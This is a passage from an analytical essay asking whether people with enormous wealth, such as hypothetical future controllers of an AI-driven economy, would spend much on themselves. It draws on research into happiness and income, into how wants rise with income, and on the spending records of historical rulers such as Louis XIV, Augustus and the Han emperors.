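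### Rich countries and the Easterlin paradox

Economists have also disputed whether countries become happier as they grow richer. In 1974, Richard Easterlin observed that average happiness in the United States had shown no clear upward trend despite strong economic growth, a finding that became known as the Easterlin paradox. This may be because people compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer, or because they get used to what they have.

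A milder version of the claim is that growth makes people happier only until they have met their basic needs. Richard Layard, who helped produce the η estimate of 1.26, argued in 2003 that a country's happiness no longer seems to depend on its income once that income exceeds $15,000 per person. Easterlin himself held that rising national income brings no lasting gain in happiness at any income level.

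In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) tested the milder version with Gallup data from 155 countries. They measured how much life evaluation rises with the logarithm of national income per person, separately for countries above and below $15,000. The slope was 0.67 among the rich countries, where a plateau would have put it near zero, and 0.25 among the poor ones. The same percentage difference in income therefore went with a larger difference in well-being among the rich countries. Other surveys mostly gave similar results, though some of the smaller ones were too imprecise to be conclusive.

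The main evidence for a plateau comes from a 2018 paper by Jebb, Tay, Diener and Oishi, who studied individuals around the world. According to Killingsworth's summary, they found that emotional well-being leveled off at about $75,000 and life evaluation at a higher income. The emotional well-being result is open to the same objection as the 2010 study, because it relied on the same kind of yes-or-no questions, but the life evaluation result is not. The Hustle reports figures from Purdue University in which the income with the highest life satisfaction ranges from $45,000 in Eastern Europe to $125,000 in Australia. If these figures are right, the threshold depends heavily on where people live, which would be surprising if it simply marked the point at which material needs are met.

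Easterlin's original claim is about change over time, so comparisons between countries cannot settle it. In *Economic development and emotional well-being*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) followed 33 European countries over four survey rounds between 2006 and 2023, with 177,948 respondents. They measured emotional well-being by asking how often people had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed in the past week, with four answers to choose from instead of two. Emotional well-being and life satisfaction were higher when a country's income was above its own average for the period, and they were also higher in richer countries.

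Some of Fors Connolly and colleagues' results are consistent with levelling off. Emotional gains within a country became smaller as its income rose further above its own average. In several rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, well-being and income did not rise together at all. They also cite Easterlin and O'Connor's study of ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018, which found no significant long-run relation between economic growth and happiness. Easterlin and O'Connor attributed the trends in happiness to how generous welfare programmes were.

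The paradox is less relevant to controllers than it first appears, because it concerns whole populations growing richer together, while a controller would become vastly richer than almost everyone else. Killingsworth offers an explanation for the American case that fits both kinds of evidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, he points out that most of the recent income gains went to the richest Americans, for whom each extra dollar matters least. National happiness could then stagnate even though every individual would be happier with a higher income.

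### A billionfold rise is about thirty doublings

If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, equal percentage increases in income bring equal gains in well-being, so a rise from $20,000 to $60,000 adds as much as a rise from $60,000 to $180,000. Kahneman and Deaton connect this with Weber's law in psychology, which says that people notice proportional changes in a sound or a light more than absolute ones.

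Even enormous increases in wealth amount to few doublings. A thousandfold increase is about 10 doublings, a billionfold increase is about 30, and an increase of twenty orders of magnitude is about 66. Killingsworth's phone data cover about six doublings, from incomes of $10,000 to the $625,000 he assigned to the top group.

Income doubles roughly four times between $15,000 and $250,000. A five-point difference in happiness over that range is about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, a billionfold rise in income would add about 37 points on the 100-point scale, and someone who started at 65 would reach 100 after about 28 doublings. A rise of twenty orders of magnitude would add about 82 points, but a person starting at 65 can gain only 35.

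The same calculation with other reported slopes gives very different results. Kahneman and Deaton's average ladder score was 6.76, and the other starting points in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | Gain per doubling | Starting score | Rise in income that would bring a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary happiness, US individuals (0–100) | 1.2 | 65 | More than 300 million times |
| Ladder, US individuals (0–10) | 0.32 | 6.76 | About 1,100 times |
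| Emotional well-being, European countries (0–10) | 0.61 | 7 | About 30 times |
| Life satisfaction, European countries (0–10) | 0.93 | 7 | About 9 times |

The average American household of 2008 would reach a perfect score on the ladder at an income of roughly $60–80 million a year. The slopes are steeper for countries than for individuals, probably in part because national wealth comes with things that one person cannot easily buy, such as a trustworthy society. The individual slopes are therefore a better guide to what a controller could gain by becoming richer.

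These figures are not forecasts, because an average score cannot rise past the top of its scale and a logarithmic relation must therefore flatten eventually. The flattening might mean that people cannot become more satisfied, or only that the questionnaire has no higher answer, as happened with the yes-or-no questions of 2010. A person who gives her life 10 out of 10 may still prefer a better one. The distances between answers are also uncertain. Stevenson and Wolfers note that their method treats the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" as equal to the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Without an assumption of this kind, survey answers can show that richer people are happier, but not how quickly their gains diminish.

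### Happiness and demand

The evidence suggests that well-being keeps rising after people have met their material needs, at least up to incomes of several hundred thousand dollars, though the returns may diminish very quickly. Killingsworth's results imply that an extra dollar adds 100 times as much happiness for someone earning $40,000 a year as for someone earning $4 million. If income rose a billionfold, an extra dollar would add a billionth as much happiness as before.

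Even if happiness keeps rising with income, people may therefore spend only a small share of their resources on themselves. The controller with logarithmic returns from spending on herself and linear returns from spending on others would become happier each time she doubled her own spending, yet she gives nearly everything away.

A plateau in happiness would not guarantee a small share either. Killingsworth argues that if extra money brought the wealthy less and less happiness, they would eventually stop chasing higher incomes. That holds only if people pursue money to be happy, and his 2021 results give some reason to doubt that they do. The more strongly people saw money as a sign of success, the less happy they were on average, and he found no income at which people who held this view were happier than others.

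Donnelly and colleagues asked the millionaires in their second survey how much richer they would have to be to move one point up the happiness scale. About 37% replied that no increase would change their happiness. Some may have been content with what they had, while others may have thought no realistic sum would help. The most common answer among the rest was that their wealth would have to double. People with $1 million and people with more than $10 million gave the same pattern of answers.

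## Do people's wants grow with their means?

A person who has everything she wants today may want more once she is richer. If wants grow as fast as wealth, controllers' selfish desires will never level off, however modest they look now. Economists have argued about this since a 1930 forecast that turned out half right.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, barring major wars or population growth. He divided their needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, and relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them puts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs,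 in the sense that they would prefer to put their further energies into something other than economic gain.

Keynes therefore expected working hours to fall to about three a day, or fifteen a week. He thought this would satisfy most people, who would work even that much only because habit would make them discontented with nothing to do. He added that it would remain reasonable to seek wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to seek it for oneself. The abundance argument includes much the same prediction about controllers.

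Incomes grew about as much as Keynes expected, but working hours fell much less. *How Much Is Enough?* (Skidelsky, 2013) gives the standard working week in 1930 as 50 hours. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* puts the average in rich countries now at a little under 40. On these figures, the week has shortened by a little over 10 hours, while Keynes expected it to shorten by 35.

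One explanation is that most people never got rich enough to stop working for more. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Keynes could then still be right about human wants, but the well-off should have cut their hours. The economist Basu (2024) writes that competition instead drives the wealthy to work more than ever, while poorer people work less than they used to, partly because there are fewer jobs. This fits what Keynes wrote about relative needs, and it weakens the hope that controllers will stop seeking more once they have enough.

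People may also have found new things to buy and taken their gains as goods instead of free time. Some like their jobs, and few employers offer a fifteen-hour week to those who don't. Hours of work are therefore a poor measure of how much people want for themselves. The forecast also covers only an eightfold rise from 1930 incomes, or three doublings. Its failure suggests that most people's wants do not level off within that range, but a controller's wealth might double thirty times or more.

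### The price of an ideal life

In a study published in 2022, the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", without worrying about whether they could achieve it, and to choose how much money they would have in it. Bain explains in ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life* that people might name a smaller sum if they pictured the long hours or risky investments needed to earn it. The researchers therefore asked them to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and all were equally likely. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

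Someone with unlimited wants should choose the top prize, but Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that fewer than 25% of participants did. A majority chose $10 million or less in most countries, including the United Kingdom, and $1 million or less in India and Russia.

The share choosing $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39% between countries. It was higher in countries where people more readily accept inequality and where life centres more on the group. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose it, compared with fewer than 20% of Britons. According to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, China was an exception because few people there had unlimited wants, although the country scores high on both traits. Younger people chose the $100 billion more often than older people, but gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference.

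These answers measure wants in general, not just selfish ones. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values. Some of them may have had quite limited wants for themselves.

The majority's answers pose a different problem for the abundance argument. A winner could have given away whatever she did not need, so someone who valued each additional life saved as much as the last should have chosen $100 billion even if she wanted only $1 million for herself. Most people chose less. Either they did not think of giving the surplus away, or their altruism levels off too.

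### Can people foresee what they would want?

One objection is that most participants had modest means and could not know what they would want with more. For example, someone who has never owned a large house does not think about the cost of staffing one. The finding on socioeconomic status is only weak evidence against this objection. Richer participants should have chosen larger prizes if wants grow with means, but each prize was ten times the one before. If people with four times the income wanted twice as much money, most of them would still have chosen the same prize, and the difference would have been hard to detect.

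In an older American survey that ran for 16 years, people said which goods on a list of ten they had and which they wanted. The list included a vacation home, a second car and travel abroad. Richard Easterlin, the economist behind the Easterlin paradox, concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the survey using all 11,865 respondents. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average, and that about a third had none. Bain argues that Easterlin used narrow subsets of the data and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income, though the survey had recorded income.

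A list of ten goods cannot show whether wants have a limit, because someone who owns all ten may want an eleventh. Reviewers raised this objection, and Bain replied that it applies equally to Easterlin's conclusion. He also points to broader questions in the same survey, in which only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for wealth seems to depend partly on the era. The reanalysis is good evidence that some people feel they have enough at ordinary incomes, but it cannot show whether they would still feel that way at much higher incomes.

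### How "enough" moves with income

Hedonic adaptation is the return of felt well-being towards its earlier level after circumstances change. The pleasure of a pay rise or a new house, for example, fades. Aspiration adaptation is a change in the standard people use to judge what they have. A salary that seemed generous to a graduate may seem barely adequate to the same person at forty.

The economist Bernard van Praag developed a way to measure how much people's income standards rise with their own income. In his income evaluation question, people state what household income they would call very low, low, insufficient, just sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. Rich and poor people in similar households would give similar figures if their standards were absolute, while someone with twice the income would give figures twice as high if standards were completely relative.

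*The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (Van Praag, 2004) analysed responses from nearly 4,000 West German workers in 1997. Workers with 10% more income gave figures about 5% higher for the incomes they would call "very low" through "very good". Van Praag calls this effect preference drift and measures it on a scale from 0, for absolute standards, to 1, for completely relative ones. The German drift was 0.53, about halfway. It rose from 0.47 for a "very low" income to 0.57 for a "very good" one, while family size had less and less effect on the figures. He concludes that as people get richer, their needs become less pressing and their standards depend more on comparison with what they are used to.

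Drift makes a gain look larger beforehand than it feels later. Before a pay rise, a worker judges the new income by her present standards. Her standards then rise with her income, and on van Praag's scale she keeps about 47% of the improvement she expected. The psychologists Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. They and Easterlin were inclined to think the whole gain disappears, which would require a drift of 1, but van Praag could not confirm this in his data.

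Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found a similar pattern among more than 4,000 residents of Switzerland. People with 10% more income named a "sufficient" income 4.2% higher. Those who named a higher sum were less satisfied with their lives than others with the same income. When income and aspirations were both higher by the same percentage, satisfaction was almost the same, so the gap between the two seemed to matter much more than income.

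The gap was smaller for richer people, because their aspirations had not risen as fast as their incomes. Stutzer also found that aspirations rise faster and further when a household's finances improve than they fall when its finances worsen. Other people also influenced aspirations, which were higher in richer communities, especially among people who had contact with their neighbours.

Most of this evidence compares different people at one time, so other explanations are possible. People who understate their income may also understate what they need, and Stutzer notes that unhappy people may name a high sum because they think more money would help. When he dropped the least satisfied respondents, higher aspirations still went with lower satisfaction, though the effect was somewhat smaller. The pattern also appears outside wealthy countries. Using a survey of rural China, *Income, aspirations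 and the hedonic treadmill in a poor society* (2012) found that the minimum income people said they needed rose with their actual income, and that a higher minimum went with lower well-being.

Donnelly and colleagues' survey of millionaires is weak evidence that the rich keep raising their idea of enough. Among those who thought more money would help, the most common wish was to double their wealth, however rich they already were. This could reflect much stronger adaptation, but it would also happen with unchanged standards if happiness rises with the logarithm of wealth, because each doubling would then add the same amount of happiness.

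### When wants converge and when they run away

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and says she would need $100,000 to have enough. With a drift of 0.5, doubling her income raises that figure by about 41%, so when she reaches $100,000, she says she needs about $141,000. When she reaches $141,000, she says she needs about $168,000. Each step is smaller than the last, and her income and the amount she says she needs meet at $200,000.

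In general, if she starts out needing R times her income and her drift is d, her income has to grow by a factor of R^(1/(1 − d)) before she has enough. Here R is 2. The last column of the table shows what happens if her income grows a billionfold.

| Drift | Income at which she has enough | "Enough" as a share of her income after a billionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.6 | About $283,000 | 0.05% |
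| 0.9 | About $51 million | 25% |
| 1 | Never | 200% |
| 1.1 | Never | About 1,600% |

If the drift is below 1, a person's wealth eventually overtakes her wants. Her idea of enough can keep growing forever and still shrink to a tiny share of her wealth. At a drift of 0.5, for example, a billionfold rise in wealth makes her idea of enough only about 32,000 times larger, so she ends up with far more than she says she needs. At a drift of exactly 1, she always needs twice what she has, and above 1, she falls further behind as she gets richer.

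Van Praag's German estimates imply that wants level off quickly. By these estimates, a worker living alone would call her own income just sufficient at about 2,250 marks a month, good at about 4,500 and very good at about 10,200. Adaptation at the measured rates therefore supports the view that selfish wants would take only a small share of a vast fortune, although people often cite adaptation as evidence that wants have no limit.

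This result depends on the drift staying well below 1 at incomes far beyond those of German workers. It may not, because the drift rises from 0.47 for "very low" to 0.57 for "very good", and it might be even higher if people were asked for the most they could ever use. With a drift of 0.99, wants would still level off in theory, but the woman in the example would need an income of about $6 × 10³⁴. People who call their income very good might also still accept more, and they may spend well above what they call enough.

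### New goods and new wants

Van Praag's survey measured drift in a single year, when everyone could buy roughly the same goods. Over longer periods, new products appear, and people may raise their idea of enough even if their own incomes stay the same.

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. This happens passively when people see what their neighbours own and want it too, and actively when firms advertise. If wants grow along with output, higher output need not make anyone better off. Galbraith compared this to a man who cultivates demons that make him crave silk shirts or kitchenware. Trying to satisfy the demons only stirs them up, so the man might wonder whether getting rid of some would help him more than acquiring more goods.

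Galbraith concluded that these wants cannot be very urgent, because hungry people don't need advertising to make them want food. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes them unimportant. Literature has value, he argued, even though nobody wanted novels before they were written. He thought innate wants probably extend only to food, shelter and sex, so Galbraith's argument would dismiss nearly everything in civilised life. Hayek also argued that producers cannot determine what people want, because each competes with many others for the same customers.

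Galbraith and Hayek agree that new goods bring new wants, and two centuries of evidence support them. They disagree about whether satisfying such wants does people any good. For the self-interested share, it matters more how strongly people feel the new wants and how much it costs to satisfy them.

*Income aspirations, television and happiness* (2006) offers some evidence on how people acquire new wants. In a large international survey, extra income raised satisfaction less among heavy television viewers than among occasional ones. This fits the idea that television raises aspirations, though heavy viewers may differ from other people in ways the survey did not record. A controller who owned the whole economy could stop the advertising but might still copy the habits of other controllers.

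People could also keep developing new wants after they no longer need to work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people develop superintelligent AI safely and govern it well, so that wealth is immense and human labour is obsolete. He compares people in that position to a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure and has no idea what to do with it, but he does not assume that they would run out of things to want. According to Readsome's summary of the book, technology might create new needs, such as life extension or digital immortality, that could stay expensive for a long time.

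Many new wants are cheap to satisfy once someone has invented the means. Hayek's examples were the novels of Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope, which cost very little to print. The antibiotic that might have saved Nathan Rothschild is cheap today. A thousand new wants of this kind would barely affect how a controller divides up galaxies. Life extension might also be cheap if its cost lies mostly in research, because treating each additional person could then cost little.

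Wants of this kind raise the self-interested share only if their total cost grows at least as fast as wealth. That could happen if inventors keep finding new goods fast enough, as in Trammell's model, or if a single new good can absorb unlimited resources, even if people want it only weakly.

### Endless demand or wasted spending?

Adaptation seems to support opposite conclusions. If the pleasure of each gain fades, people may keep seeking the next one forever, but a person who understood that the spending achieves nothing would stop. Both conclusions apply fully only when the drift is 1, meaning that the whole gain fades. At the measured rates, roughly half of each expected gain lasts, so further spending brings less satisfaction than people expect, but still some.

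Van Praag suggests that people judge decisions by the standards they hold beforehand, and so expect about twice the gain they will get. A well-advised controller could correct for this. In the earlier model, the controller with logarithmic returns for herself and linear returns for others kept 0.9 units of wealth. If she counted only 47% of her expected selfish gains, she would keep about 0.43 and give away the rest. The correction would matter far more if she had a linear want that she valued only slightly more than helping others. With the same discount applied to that want, she would give others all the wealth she had planned to spend on it.

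She would have a better chance of noticing this than most people do, since she could afford excellent advisers and might live long enough to watch the pleasure of many purchases fade. Some of the millionaires who told Donnelly and colleagues that no increase in wealth would make them happier may already have noticed. But she may notice only after she has grown used to owning a thousand galaxies. If aspirations rise more easily than they fall, as Stutzer found, she may then find it painful to give them up, even though she would never have missed them if she had started with one.

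The advice would also make little difference to people who want wealth for reasons other than enjoying it. Keynes expected some people to go on blindly pursuing wealth after everyone else had stopped. He called their trait "purposiveness", and described a man who doesn't love his cat, only its kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens. Such a man always puts off enjoyment, so telling him that his next fortune will bring little pleasure gives him no reason to stop.

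Others might accept the evidence on adaptation and still have good reason to keep striving for more. Berggren, in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, argues that people who refine their wants also raise the standards by which they judge their lives, so each improvement satisfies them only briefly. A life of ambitious striving may therefore be less happy but better. A controller who agreed would accept fading satisfaction for the sake of a better life, so the evidence would not persuade her to want less.

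## What did rulers with vast surpluses spend on themselves?

Historical rulers are the closest examples of people whose means far exceeded their needs. Scheidel and Friesen (2009) estimate in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* that a mid-second-century Roman emperor had a yearly budget about 3.5 million times his subjects' average income. No survey of happiness or aspirations covers anyone that far above the average.

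Rulers spent their money on bodily comfort, palaces and display, monuments, gifts that kept powerful people loyal, and war. Even if they spent little on comfort, that would only partly support the hope about controllers, because palaces and tombs built for a ruler's own glory are self-interested spending too.

### The French court

Some of the most detailed accounts come from France. The historian Jeroen Duindam studied the archives of the French and Austrian Habsburg courts for his book *Vienna and Versailles* (2003). According to Wade's review of the book, Duindam separated the cost of the ruler's household from the cost of government, as far as the surviving records allow. His yearly averages for France, in millions of livres, cover the first half of the seventeenth century and most of Louis XIV's personal rule.

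| Spending | 1600–1656 | 1662–1695 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's household | 3.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 times |
| Pensions and gifts | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 times |
| Households of other royals | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 times |
| Buildings | 0.45 | 4.7 | 10 times |
| Household troops | 0.26 | 1.5 | 6 times |
| Whole court | 8.4 | 18.8 | 2.3 times |

The livre lost some of its silver over the century, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the increases themselves.

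The king's household paid for his table, chamber, stables, chapel, guards, musicians and hunt. Even the household's spending overstates what he spent on his own comfort, because it also supported the nobles who ran the household. Around 1680 its head, the grand maître, received 3,600 livres in wages and 56,800 in extras.

Duindam puts court spending at very roughly 14–18% of all state spending in seventeenth-century France and the Habsburg lands. The king's household made up 27–36% of French court spending, or about 4 to 6.5% of state spending. According to Scheidel and Friesen, the French state in 1700 took about 5% of national output. On these figures, the household of Louis XIV, who was famous for his extravagance, would have cost 0.2 or 0.3% of national output, and his whole court less than 1%.

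The court's share varied widely around these averages. It could fall below 5% during a war and approach 40% in the first years of peace, when kings paid overdue wages and restored the court's splendour. War and the debts from earlier wars almost always cost more than the court did.

Spending on buildings grew much faster than any other part of court spending. It accounted for about 41% of the increase between the two periods, while the king's household accounted for 20%. The crown spent only 10,435 livres on buildings in 1649, during a civil war, and 15.3 million in 1685, which was half of all court spending that year.

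Nobody knows exactly how much of this went to Versailles, and Brewminate's *Power and Pomp at Versailles* calls the final cost impossible to determine. MoneyMuseum's *Versailles a case of squandering* puts it at 25 million livres, less than 1% of a total state budget of 26 billion over the years of construction. That budget total cannot be right, because it would require about 470 million livres a year for 55 years, and MoneyMuseum itself puts French spending in 1664 at 63 million. Duindam's averages imply about 160 million livres for all royal buildings between 1662 and 1695, or roughly 4% of state spending. That would not have ruined France, but it was nearly as much as the king's household cost.

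When rulers had to choose between spending on display and spending on war, they usually chose war. In the 1670s and 1680s Louis XIV ordered solid silver furniture worth 10 million livres, including tubs for his orange trees. In 1689 he had it melted down to help pay for the Nine Years' War. According to the duc de Saint-Simon's memoirs, the dying king told his heir not to copy his taste for building or for war.

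### Did kings have to put on a show?

The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Court Society* (1969) that nobles at court had to live as lavishly as their rank required, whatever their income, or lose standing. He saw Versailles as a way to control great lords who had once held real power, by having them compete for honours instead of rebelling. On this account, magnificence was a cost of ruling, and a controller with no nobles to subdue could save the money.

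Duindam sees the leading families at the French court as a power elite who used it to their own advantage, rather than as nobles trapped in a cage. The court was largest in the 1580s and the 1650s, when the crown was weak and senior courtiers could fill it with their own followers. Louis XIV reduced the number of noble courtiers, but he could not easily dismiss those who remained, because their families had bought their offices and expected to pass them on. The post of grand chambellan, for example, was worth about 800,000 livres.

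Elias and Duindam disagree about who had the upper hand, but on both accounts much of the money bought political peace and did little for the king's enjoyment. Courts elsewhere may have worked similarly. In *A Global Social History of Princes, Courts and Elites*, Duindam (2024) describes courtiers around the world as connecting the ruler to the provinces, and criticises the habit of contrasting oriental despots with Western monarchs whose power was limited.

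The building figures are harder to explain as spending the king could not avoid, because the crown built most when Louis was secure and least when it was in danger. The Habsburg emperors also got by with much less, although they formally outranked the king of France. They built less, kept their private rooms closed to most visitors, and spent a smaller share of a much smaller budget on their court. Rank alone therefore doesn't explain how much rulers spent on display. The emperors' smaller revenues explain part of the difference, but not why the court's share was lower too.

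Habsburg revenue rose sharply in the eighteenth century. Court spending also rose, but more slowly, so its share of the budget fell. This fits the abundance argument. However, the increase in revenue was tiny compared with a millionfold rise, and the money the court did not take went to the state, not to charity.

### Roman emperors

Scheidel and Friesen estimate that the Roman Empire's annual output around AD 150 was 17–19 billion sesterces (the Roman unit of account) and that the imperial budget was about 900 million, or 5% of output. Nobody recorded the size of the Roman economy, so they estimated it from wheat prices, wages, subsistence needs and comparisons with other pre-industrial societies, and they call the result "controlled conjecture". They doubt their output figure is off by more than 20%. Scheidel (2022), in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, defends this approach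 and reports that newer statistical modelling has improved on earlier estimates.

Roman emperors spent most of their budget on soldiers. *The Imperial finances* (2008), a chapter on the emperors from Augustus to Vitellius, starts with the cost of the standing army, in which a legionary earned 900 sesterces a year. By the early third century the army took around 70% of state spending. The rest covered officials, handouts and public works as well as the emperor's own expenses.

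No surviving account shows separately what an emperor spent on his own comfort, but the incomes of rich Romans give a sense of scale. Scheidel and Friesen put the average senator's income at a little over HS300,000. An emperor who lived like a hundred such senators would have spent about HS30 million a year, or 3% of the budget and less than 0.2% of the empire's output. Emperors also had private estates and could confiscate their enemies' property, so they had more to spend than the budget alone.

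Augustus, the first emperor, left a list of what he had given away. Adams (2001), in *Augustus' Finances*, sets this list beside a rough estimate of his income, at least HS2.5 billion over his career, most of it from the conquest of Egypt and from other people's wills. The gifts that Adams itemises come to more than HS1.16 billion:

- HS400 million went in grants to discharged soldiers, HS170 million to a new military treasury and about HS160 million to buy land in the provinces.
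- HS150 million went to the public treasury, on four occasions.
- In 2 BC each of 200,000 ordinary citizens of Rome received HS240, more than a quarter of a legionary's yearly pay.

Soldiers and veterans received over 60% of the total. Augustus also paid for eight gladiatorial shows, 26 beast hunts and a mock sea battle with 3,000 fighters, for which he built a lake and an aqueduct. He left HS150 million to his heirs and HS90 million to soldiers and citizens.

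These gifts and legacies leave more than a billion sesterces of Augustus's estimated income unaccounted for. Some of it went on temples and wars, but the sources don't show how much he spent on public purposes and how much on private luxury. Augustus also chose what to list, and he wrote the text for bronze tablets outside his own mausoleum, where it served as a monument to him.

Later emperors could not stop the handouts. In an essay reprinted with Jongman's *Afterword* (2017), Keith Hopkins writes that Rome consumed far more in taxes than it paid, and that over 200,000 people there received free wheat.

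### Tombs and favourites in Han China

The Han dynasty ruled China at roughly the same time and raised revenue on a similar scale. Its emperors built some of the most elaborate tombs on record. In a chapter of Scheidel's *State Power in Ancient China and Rome* (2015), the historian Carlos Noreña describes how the Han state founded towns near its capital to maintain the imperial tombs and moved large numbers of people there from distant parts of the empire.

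Tombs are an unusually clear example of self-interested spending that has nothing to do with comfort, since the owner uses one only after he dies. A tomb with its own town also keeps consuming resources after the ruler's death. The cost is hard to express as a share of Han revenue because much of it was labour and uprooted families. If future controllers wanted something similar on a larger scale, nothing in the Han example suggests a point at which they would have enough.

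In a different chapter, Scheidel estimates that the Roman emperor paid his top officials dramatically more than the Han emperor did, and he links this to the greater vulnerability of Roman regimes. But salaries were only part of what rulers paid for loyalty. ZME Science's *Rome's inequality was bad but China's Han dynasty was even worse* reports that Han emperors gave favoured families the right to collect taxes from groups of households. One official received payments worth 10 million coins a year from more than 13,000 families. These gifts never passed through the treasury as spending, and the emperor could take them back. The Liang family dominated the court from AD 135 until 159, when the emperor and his eunuchs destroyed it and confiscated its wealth.

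### Tinpots and totalitarians

These cases raise the question of whether rulers buy loyalty and armies in order to live well, or live modestly in order to become more powerful. Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) builds an economic model around this difference. In the model, a dictator stays in office through repression, which punishes opposition, and through loyalty, which he earns with benefits and good economic performance. Both require resources. Repression alone is risky, because frightened subjects pretend to support him while they plot.

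Wintrobe describes two extreme types of ruler. A tinpot buys only as much loyalty and repression as he needs to remain in office, and spends the rest on what Wintrobe calls the fruits of office: "palaces, Mercedes-Benzes, Swiss bank accounts". A totalitarian spends little on himself and as much as he can on increasing his power over the population.

As an illustration, suppose a tinpot and a totalitarian each have revenue of 100, staying in office costs at least 60, and the totalitarian lives on 5. The tinpot consumes 40, while the totalitarian spends 95 on power. If revenue doubles and the cost of staying in office does not change, the tinpot's consumption rises to 140, or from 40% of revenue to 70%, and the totalitarian's spending on power rises to 195. If higher revenue attracts more rivals, so that staying in office always costs 60% of revenue, the tinpot's share stays at 40%. Under either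 assumption, more revenue does not shrink the share a tinpot consumes.

The two types also change their use of repression in opposite ways. Wintrobe finds that when economic performance declines, a tinpot represses more because he must make up for lost loyalty to survive. A totalitarian represses less, because he has less loyalty to draw on and would lose more than he gained by applying further pressure. When the economy improves, the tinpot can repress less and keep the money he saves, while the totalitarian uses the extra loyalty to tighten his control.

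Wintrobe later expanded the model into a book. Times Higher Education's review, *Purge to succeed*, lists two more types, the tyrant and an idealised "timocrat", and gives the Shah of Iran as an example of a tinpot who made the wrong choice by relaxing repression in response to a worsening economy. Capéau applies similar reasoning to a dictator whose income comes from exporting a single crop. The dictator can pay farmers more and win their loyalty, or keep the difference between the local and world price and spend it on repression. A rise in the world price can therefore lead to either benevolent rule or tyranny, even among dictators who care only about power.

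Wintrobe's model assumes that a tinpot consumes whatever is left over, so it does not show that his appetite is unlimited. Money kept in a Swiss bank account is not consumption in the ordinary sense. Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled the Philippines until 1986, is a standard example of a tinpot. In 2003 the Philippine Supreme Court awarded the state about $658 million from Swiss deposits that the court traced to his family. Marcos may have hidden the money because he expected to need it in exile, wanted to leave it to his children, or had run out of things to buy. Estimates of what he stole differ widely, and none measures what he spent on himself. The unspent part could be evidence for either side, as with billionaires who reinvest their income.

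In the general version of the model, a dictator values both consumption and power, and most real rulers lie between the tinpot and totalitarian extremes. As with a controller who has several wants, a dictator who starts as a tinpot will behave more like a totalitarian as his revenue grows if his enjoyment of extra consumption falls faster than his enjoyment of extra power. He would then spend a shrinking share on his own comfort, but the rest would go toward power rather than to other people. That spending would be self-interested if he enjoyed being obeyed, but not if he wanted power to impose a creed.

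### How small was the selfish share?

In every case with usable figures, rulers spent the most on war and only a small part on personal comfort. Display and loyalty payments, which are hard to separate, came in between. If we count the wars Louis fought for glory along with his court, the share of French spending that went to himself could be well above half. But he also fought to protect his borders and allies, and no account book separates the cost of his wars by motive.

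The low cost of comfort supports a limited version of the hope that self-interested desires level off. Epicurus and Smith were right that a king can only eat so much, and servants, horses and musicians also cost little compared with a state's income. Even absolute rulers seem to have had desires for bodily comfort that limited resources could satisfy. The tenfold rise in building suggests that money left over from comfort can go to display, although one king's example can't show that this is true of people in general.

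Emperors who wanted ever more for themselves would have had a reason to tax much more than 5% of output. Scheidel's chapter describes both Rome and Han China as low-tax regimes, and attributes this to the lack of rivals strong enough to threaten them. On this view, war raised taxes more than rulers' private wants did. However, low revenue does not prove that emperors wanted little. Tax collectors kept part of what they took, landowners evaded payment, and most peasants lived close to subsistence. An emperor who demanded more might also have lost his throne.

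### Why controllers might differ

Like Nathan Rothschild, these rulers could buy only what existed. Louis XIV lost his son to smallpox in 1711, when there was no vaccine. Rulers spent little on their own comfort partly because there was little medicine, travel or entertainment to buy at the time.

Ancient writers also shaped the evidence. They tend to report that bad emperors left the treasury empty and good ones left a surplus, which may reflect their opinions of the emperors more than the actual finances. Stories of extravagance survive because people enjoyed telling them. A frugal emperor would have given writers less to tell, so famous examples probably overstate how much rulers usually consumed.

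Even good archives mix private and public money. Duindam's category of pensions includes the ruler's privy purse, rewards for ministers and small payments to converts. In Vienna, some apparent gifts to courtiers probably repaid loans they had made to the emperor. Augustus subsidised the state treasury from his own fortune, while modern kleptocrats take state money for themselves.

These rulers also depended on generals, tax collectors and nobles who could desert them, and they spent much of their money keeping those people loyal. A controller who no longer depended on anyone could spend that money on himself, on others or on some cause. We cannot tell from historical budgets which he would choose, because no emperor or king was ever in that position.

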